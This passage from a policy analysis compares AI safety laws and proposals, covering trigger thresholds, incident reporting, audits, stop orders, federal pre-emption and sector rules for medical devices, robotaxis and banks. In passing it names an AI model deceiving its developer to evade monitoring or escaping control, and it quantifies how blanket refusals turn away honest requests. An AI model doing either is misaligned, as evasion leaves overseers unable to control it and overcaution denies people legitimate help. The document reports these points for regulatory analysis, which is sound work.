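The third company is rich and its models are harmless. A carmaker that spent $2 billion a year on software to recognise pedestrians would be outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only work on broadly capable models. Somebody has to decide which models are broad enough, which is again a technical question but should seldom be hard to answer. A company that spent $2 billion on a mediocre general-purpose chatbot would be covered. It could easily afford to publish a safety plan, and outsiders might not know that its models were harmless until they read it.

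### How lawmakers have combined the tests

Most recent American laws and bills use both compute and money as triggers. The table shows what brings a developer or model under each one, including Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026.

| Law or proposal | Trigger |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision that a model has comparable capabilities |
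| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations. For "large" developers, also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended) | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a "frontier developer", with no minimum revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, all developers | More than 10^26 operations |
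| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Anthropic's framework, the basis of its draft bill | More than 10^25 operations, and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

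The Illinois entry follows from FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which found that the Great American AI Act differed from all three state laws by adding a revenue threshold for frontier developers. New York's original bill used a developer's spending on compute, but the state replaced this with a revenue test close to California's.

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026. A company spokesperson said that the draft bill represents the framework's proposals (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Anthropic has since promised to rewrite part of the draft, but that part concerns which state laws the bill would override (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

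The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. A company could meet its $1 billion test by spending an average of $333 million a year for three years, a third of the yearly spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording requires. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top group.

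In all the American proposals with a money test, a company has to meet the compute test as well, so the money test can only reduce the number of companies covered. That helps when cheaper computing brings many ordinary developers over the compute threshold, but it still leaves out a dangerous model trained with less compute. A law that applied to companies above either the compute or the spending threshold would cover more of them, including a rich company that had found a way to train powerful models with little compute, though not a poor company that had done the same.

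Anthropic's proposal partly does this. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Its own framework lowers the threshold to 10^25, so it relies mainly on revenue and spending tests to exempt smaller developers. Meeting either test is enough, so the framework would also cover a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. Anthropic would meet all of these tests itself, and the smaller companies it competes with would be exempt, so its proposal does not simply move the burden onto rivals.

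The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses computing power alone as its trigger, with no financial threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would require testing before a model could be sold, so a badly set trigger would have serious consequences.

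### Triggers based on what a model can do

Compute and money are both proxies, so it may seem simpler to regulate dangerous abilities directly. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities and also cover systems that combine several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A capability trigger could cover a small distilled model or a group of cheap agents working together, and it would not go out of date when training became more efficient. Anthropic's framework says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

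The difficulty is that somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, or not to disclose them. Suppose a thorough test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing an ability that would bring duties worth $20 million. The expected cost of testing is:

$1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million

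A company that skips the test faces no consequences, at least until something goes wrong. Fear of a lawsuit might persuade it to test, since a court could treat the failure to do so as negligence. But the public now depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks, so even a small drop in testing would matter.

A company could also test its model poorly on purpose, for example by giving a reasoning model very little time and reporting the low score. Experts also disagree on how high a score would be dangerous. A model may acquire an ability halfway through training, before anyone can measure it properly. A capability trigger would then take effect too late to govern the training.

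A better rule would require every company above a fairly low compute or spending threshold to test its models, and would impose heavier duties only on companies whose models showed dangerous abilities. Companies could not escape those duties by skipping the test, because skipping it would be illegal. A low threshold would be tolerable because the developer of a harmless model would pay only for the test. Toner and Fist suggested something similar when they discussed covering a broad range of companies and letting them earn an exemption.

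Companies below the threshold would still have no duty to test. If one of their models performed unexpectedly well, a regulator could pay for access to it, or download it if the weights were public, and test it, much as American car inspectors buy vehicles from dealers to test. The regulator could not do this with a model that a small company kept to itself, but it might have identified DeepSeek's V3 this way, since anyone could download it.

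## What do laws aimed at developers require, and do they work?

Once a developer falls under a law, its duties can range from the lightest, publishing a safety plan, to the heaviest, stopping work on a model when an official orders it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first part of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The FRONTIER Act is still before Congress.

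| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the regulator | Published, with federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 72 hours |
| Whistle-blower rules | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | In a separate EU law | No |
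| Tests before release | Only those the developer promises | Only those the developer promises | Only those the developer promises | Yes | Mainly those the developer promises |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside testing in many cases, under the code | Yearly |
| Licence | No | Registration only | Registration only | No | Registration only |
| Stop order | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

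In the three states, the framework and audit requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a short report on each new model and report incidents.

### Safety plans, incident reports and whistle-blowers

A safety framework explains how a developer will find out whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the protection of model weights and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The law is about incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without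 real human supervision, or escaped control. Biased hiring tools and chatbots that give one patient fatal advice are far outside this definition.

Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, and SB 53 makes the promises binding. If a developer promises not to release any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and then releases one, the state attorney general can sue. But the developer may rewrite the promise first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might learn of the change only after the release. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047.

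The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. A developer that signs the code sends its framework to the Commission's AI Office and can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

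Incident reports are meant to warn officials of a danger while other developers can still guard against it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under all three state laws, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. The laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That clause is probably the only one that could apply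 to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act counts theft and loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt. The EU code also covers theft of weights and gives developers five days to report it.

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who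 noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Tests and audits

The state laws do not prescribe any tests. Before releasing a model, a large developer has to summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that promised little in its framework would therefore have little to summarise. The EU Act goes further by requiring evaluations that include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Signatories of the code also have to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The Commission can test a model itself if it doubts what the developer has told it.

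Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally called, sets out the process:

1. Each large developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
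2. The auditor examines everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that the developer published with parts blacked out. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the act, where it did not, and how good its internal controls are.
4. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report and sends the redacted copy to the state.

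This audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. It would not show whether the test was any good, because the auditor checks compliance rather than safety. The act lets the developer redact the report even when state officials ask to see it. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter about redaction. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it would have to send the Commerce Department the full version. The bill would also let auditors question staff and inspect systems as well as read documents.

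New York's RAISE Act also nearly required an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed a yearly audit among the act's duties, but the amended version that the governor signed in March 2026 doesn't require one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for audits in both of the earlier state laws.

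An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them. Factories in Gujarat used to hire the firms that checked their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it lets the developer choose the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again next year.

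*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes something closer to the Gujarat system. Government examiners would carry out all examinations at first, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. If one emerged, two private firms would examine each developer for each type of risk, with the developer choosing one firm and the government the other. Officials would still do a share of the examinations to check whether the private firms were doing the job properly.

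The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for the very largest developers. A licensed private organisation would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, with access to its records at any time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the government. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could turn out to be a lenient standard. Suppose a model promises $50 billion in benefits and has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is:

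0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

The model would pass on a simple reading, though many people would not accept a 1 in 50 chance of a disaster that size. The timing is also weak, because the duty begins one year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier that has room for a client, and would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### Registration, stop orders and fines

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement listing its addresses, contacts and main owners. This resembles a licence, but neither act lets officials refuse a company because its models are dangerous. In Illinois, the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a large developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the penalty would be $10,000 a day.

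Neither state can order a developer to stop, nor can California under SB 53. The European Commission can now require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, but this would generally not affect a model that an American laboratory used only internally.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

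Anthropic's draft bill leaves the decision to a federal judge and would also allow a halt in fewer situations. According to Baker Botts, the danger would have to be near-term, as large as the catastrophes in SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A model that helped terrorists make nerve gas would apparently not qualify. ARI suggests a compromise in which an official's order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. That seems better suited to a model that can do damage within hours, and it still gives a judge an early chance to stop officials from abusing the power. None of these orders could recall copies of an open-weight model people had already downloaded.

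The largest possible fines also differ enormously. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue publishes a required document 30 days late, and a state court treats the delay as a single first violation:

| Law | Largest fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.005% |
| FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.15% |
| EU AI Act, at 3 percent of worldwide revenue | $600 million | 3% |

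New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for each violation after the first. In all three states, these fines apply only to large developers. A frontier laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing must still report incidents, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so.

### The voluntary route in the United States

The federal government has so far relied on agreements and requests. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the procedure in August, but an official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had not published the procedure by September, so a company that wanted to cooperate could not look up what the reviewers were testing for or what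 result would lead them to ask for a delay.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that the administration has created a licensing scheme in practice, much as the Center for American Progress does. It cites two cases from June 2026, the restrictions on Anthropic's models and the delay of GPT-5.6, and the public record supports both. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after its launch seems to have resulted from the Commerce Department's export controls, not an AI safety law.

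Two cases within a few weeks are not enough to establish the claim in ARI's blueprint that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases, but they do show that a developer can find it hard to refuse a voluntary review when the same government can restrict its products by other means. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own stop order, so developers would at least know the criteria and could appeal.

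On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, AP reported. The accord is broader than the Illinois law in that it includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company. But nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

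### Do developers comply, and are people safer?

There has been little time for enforcement. California's was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine AI developers for only a few months. The states keep individual incident reports confidential and publish only anonymized summaries. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

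The large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, and justified the law by saying that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or inadequate. The law's effect is hard to separate from what companies would have done anyway, just as the effect of car safety rules is hard to measure when carmakers had already fitted the equipment voluntarily. The law may have the most effect on a company that wants to stop publishing.

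Evidence on voluntary promises is mixed. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments to the Biden White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored zero.

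Companies also change their promises. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety plan, in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise that depends on the competition is least likely to hold when developers are racing each other, which is when the public may need it most, though a company might reasonably think that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival overtake it. SB 53 would allow the same change in a framework published under the law, provided that the company explained it. ARI says that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own commitments over the past two years.

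An early dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own safety framework seemed to require for models with a high cyber risk. OpenAI denied this, saying the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had meant, whereas a regulator that wrote the standard could settle the question in advance.

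Even perfect compliance would not prove that the risk had fallen, and catastrophes are too rare to measure it directly. Suppose a law cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of five years without one would be:

- Without the law: 0.98^5 ≈ 90 percent
- With the law: 0.99^5 ≈ 95 percent

Five years without a major incident would therefore be likely whether or not the law worked, and would be almost no evidence that it had. Regulators could learn more by measuring things that can be observed often, such as how long skilled testers take to get dangerous instructions out of each new model, or how quickly developers notice an intruder. Counts of reported incidents are harder to interpret, because they could rise if companies became more careless or if they reported more honestly.

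### Four objections

Many critics expect these laws to produce paperwork. A developer that can be sued for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make vague ones, so its lawyers may gradually remove anything useful from the framework. ARI also complains that current state laws do not guarantee an adequate framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. ARI would also forbid the regulator to lower the required level of safety when it updates its standards. That would stop companies from quietly weakening their promises, but it might make officials reluctant to set a high standard, since they could not relax it if it proved a mistake.

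A second worry is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The risk is high in AI because there are few developers and they have most of the expertise. A verifier with only two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. Duflo's experiment shows that assigning auditors, instead of letting companies choose them, can help. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their verifiers, but it would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

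The argument that regulation protects large companies is stronger against licences than against the existing laws. A new company might have to wait months for a licence while established rivals went on selling. The three state laws spare smaller companies the expensive duties. If an audit cost $2 million, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.4 percent of its revenue on it. The burden could grow if customers or insurers began to demand the same audit from small developers.

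The enforcing agencies also have little experience with AI. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency management agency, while New York has created an office inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers share the cost of that office, and Illinois charges similar fees, so the agencies can hire experts without relying on the ordinary state budget. They would still have to compete with AI companies for staff. ARI suggests special pay and hiring rules for federal examiners, and permanent teams like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks.

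### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so those who want a single national rule still need Congress.

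The main proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would override state rules on developing models for three years, or longer if Congress extended the period (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still regulate uses of AI and apply their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. The FRONTIER Act, which came from this draft, has a narrower clause aimed at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would leave alone state rules on deployers, the protection of minors and the state's own AI purchases.

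Supporters can argue that a model is the same product in every state and that biological weapons and cyberattacks are matters of national security. A developer might otherwise face fifty deadlines for the same incident report. But the state laws on frontier safety are already quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models everywhere. A company can satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours and having the audit Illinois requires. The state laws also let officials accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports, though Illinois would accept one only if it also required audits.

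Opponents fear that Congress would replace the state rules with something weaker, or with nothing. States have acted faster, and each new law has been able to improve on the last, as Illinois did by adding audits. Pre-emption could also leave gaps if the federal law did not cover everything it displaced. A state could still punish an employer for using a biased hiring tool, but it might be unable to require the developer to document the data that caused the bias. States and developers would also dispute the boundary between development and use. If a state required chatbot companies to train their models not to encourage self-harm, a developer could call this a rule on development, while the state could defend it as a protection for minors.

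How far states can set their own rules depends on whether the federal law is a ceiling or a floor. If it set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a ceiling would prevent California from requiring them within 24 hours, while a floor would allow that but prevent any state from giving companies more than 72 hours. ARI favours a floor, and would not let companies use compliance with federal law as a defence in lawsuits.

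The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors at its introduction on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill went to two House committees and has not had a floor vote. After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues report. Her version would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and she may go ahead without him. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but the company has promised to revise that part.

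## What can rules on particular uses achieve?

The main federal proposals would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, and some critics of laws like SB 53 think governments should regulate little else. Use-based regulation applies to a particular task, such as diagnosing a patient, driving a car or ranking job applicants. It usually places duties on the deployer or the company that built a product for the task.

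### Harm depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might remind someone of an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, just as a colleague's email might. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

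If criminals made 100 out of every million requests for such emails, a model that refused them all would turn away 9,999 honest requests for each criminal one. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They reason in the same way about propaganda, because someone could ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

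A general-purpose model is also hard to judge before anyone has decided what to do with it. Fortune (2026) published an argument that no test before release can cover a tool that does not exist yet. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), reasons much as Andrew Ng does and would regulate high-risk applications in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. An IEEE Spectrum article titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use" comes to the same conclusion.

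Sector regulators also know what counts as good performance. A medical regulator can ask how often a program misses tumours that a radiologist would find, whereas nobody can say what error rate is acceptable for a general-purpose model. Older laws often apply without change. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law of 1996, which already limits what an AI tool may do with patients' records.

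Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument is weaker for bias and accidents. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, and that studying the model makes sense when the worry is bad medical or legal advice. They would also require whoever hosts a model, rather than the final user, to watch for misuse, because hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than a single request.

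The phishing example also depends on the model seeing only one harmless piece of the attack. An AI agent that picks the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and hides the traces sees most of the context, so its developer can reasonably train it to refuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that someone has to work out which is best in each case.

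### Medical devices

A company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software for reading mammograms in the United States, but it seldom has to produce the evidence that a drug maker would. Most devices use the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full pre-market approval.

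FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on an earlier FDA list, of which 1,195, or 96 percent, had come through the 510(k) process. Under this process, the FDA can clear a device because it resembles an older one, which the agency may have cleared for the same reason. Gaps in the evidence for the first device can carry over to all the later ones.

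Software changes more often than most medical equipment, and a company would normally need a new clearance for each significant change. To avoid this, the FDA can approve changes in advance:

1. The company describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
2. It explains how it will collect the data, retrain the software and test the result, and what performance the new version must reach.
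3. It assesses the risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company can then make the listed changes without asking again, but any other significant change needs a new application.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Like crash tests, the plans suit a single-purpose product better than a general-purpose model.

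The FDA has let many AI devices onto the market, but there is little evidence that they help patients. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 on the September 2026 list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found only three that researchers had tested on patient outcomes. A device may be useful without such a test, since a program that measures a tumour accurately probably helps the doctor, but accurate measurement does not prove that patients live longer. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a review that found public studies of clinical performance for only about half the devices.

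*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched every AI medical device the FDA had cleared with the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices had been recalled a total of 182 times, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Many recalls are for small software faults, but the number of early ones suggests that companies could have found some of the faults before selling the devices.

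The Medical Futurist reports that none of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* uses generative AI or a large language model. That claim depends on what companies disclose, because the FDA finds AI devices by searching public summaries for certain terms. In the list, the agency asks companies to mention language models so that it can identify them in future. If the claim is roughly right, the FDA has checked hundreds of programs that read scans but hardly any of the chatbots that patients ask about their symptoms. The agency regulates products by their intended purpose, so a developer that doesn't sell its chatbot for diagnosis can generally stay outside its rules.

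### Self-driving cars

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates the car and the states regulate the driver, so software that drives falls partly under both. When the first robotaxis began carrying paying passengers, no federal standard tested how well the software drove. If the car had a steering wheel and met the ordinary standards, its maker could certify it like any other. A car without a steering wheel or pedals needed an exemption from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. To get one, the maker has to show that the car is about as safe as one that meets the standards, and it can then sell up to 2,500 a year.

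NHTSA has been slow to decide on these exemptions. General Motors applied for one in 2022 for the Origin, a shuttle with no steering wheel, and withdrew the application in 2024 without receiving a decision. In June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide within months instead of years.

An order NHTSA issued in June 2021 requires companies that make or operate automated cars to report crashes that happen while the system is driving or just after it stops. At first they had one day to report a serious crash. In 2025 the agency extended this to five days and dropped the duty to report some minor crashes.

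The federal crash reports show how many crashes a company had, but not how many miles its cars drove. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles would therefore look more dangerous than one with 20 crashes in 1 million miles, even though its crash rate is a quarter as high. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, used it to compare 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving on similar roads. They reported in 2025 that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports.

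Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, shows both what such rules can do and how they can fail. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as its software tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash.

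Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The reporting rule depended on the company's honesty, although officials could check its account against video from the car. A regulator that issued permits was able to take the cars off the road within weeks, without waiting for a court to decide who was liable. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

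### Banks

Bank regulators treat a bank's models as one of the risks they supervise. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to keep a list of their models and to have people who had not built a model check it before use. The checkers had to be competent and independent enough to challenge the builders. Once a model was in use, the bank had to keep comparing its predictions with what happened. Banks also had to check models they bought, even if the seller kept the code secret.

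Examiners could criticise a bank that ignored the guidance and make it fix the problem, even though the guidance was not a law with fines attached. Their findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily measure how much good the guidance did.

One famous failure came within a year, when JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model in January 2012 to estimate how much one of its trading offices might lose. A spreadsheet in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which helped make the risk look much smaller. The office then lost more than $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found that its model reviewers had not been thorough enough. A rule that requires an independent check is of little use if the reviewer misses the mistake or feels pressured to approve the model.

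A 2026 letter on the same subject, SR 26-2, does not cover generative or agentic AI, according to Monitaur. Monitaur sells software that helps banks govern AI, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Older laws still apply, including the one that requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. But a bank's scoring formula may now get a more thorough check than a language model that reads the same customer's documents and recommends a decision.

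### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A sector regulator can't help with an AI tool that nobody's rules cover. The EU AI Act therefore lists high-risk uses across sectors, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Within each area it names particular uses, such as filtering job applications. A separate part of the Act covers AI in some products that already need safety checks.

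The duties, which are now not due to apply before December 2027, fall on the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it:

| Builder of the system | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manages risks throughout the system's life | Follows the builder's instructions |
| Checks the training data for relevance and bias | Uses suitable input data, where it controls them |
| Writes technical documents and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
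| Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Gives trained people the job of overseeing it |
| Checks that the system complies, and registers it, before sale | Tells workers and others whom the system affects |
| Monitors the system and reports serious incidents | Reports serious incidents too |

For most uses on the list, the builder checks its own system. Public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before using a system, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

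A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the duties if it does only a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting files by date. But a system that builds a profile of a person always counts as high-risk, so the hiring tool that ranks applicants would be covered. A recruitment agency with 20 employees that set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would have changed the system's purpose, and would take on the builder's duties itself. It would probably do better to buy a tool that someone else had already checked.

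### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days.

It was never clear what would count as success. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. For example, one definition might require a hiring tool to select the same share of male and female applicants, while another might require it to select every qualified applicant and nobody else. The tool cannot meet both if a larger share of the women are qualified.

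Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026. In April, a federal court blocked its enforcement during a lawsuit (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The sponsor of both laws called the first one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

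The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services from January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the duty of care, the risk programme, the yearly assessment and the self-reporting have all gone. The new law is mainly about telling people what happened:

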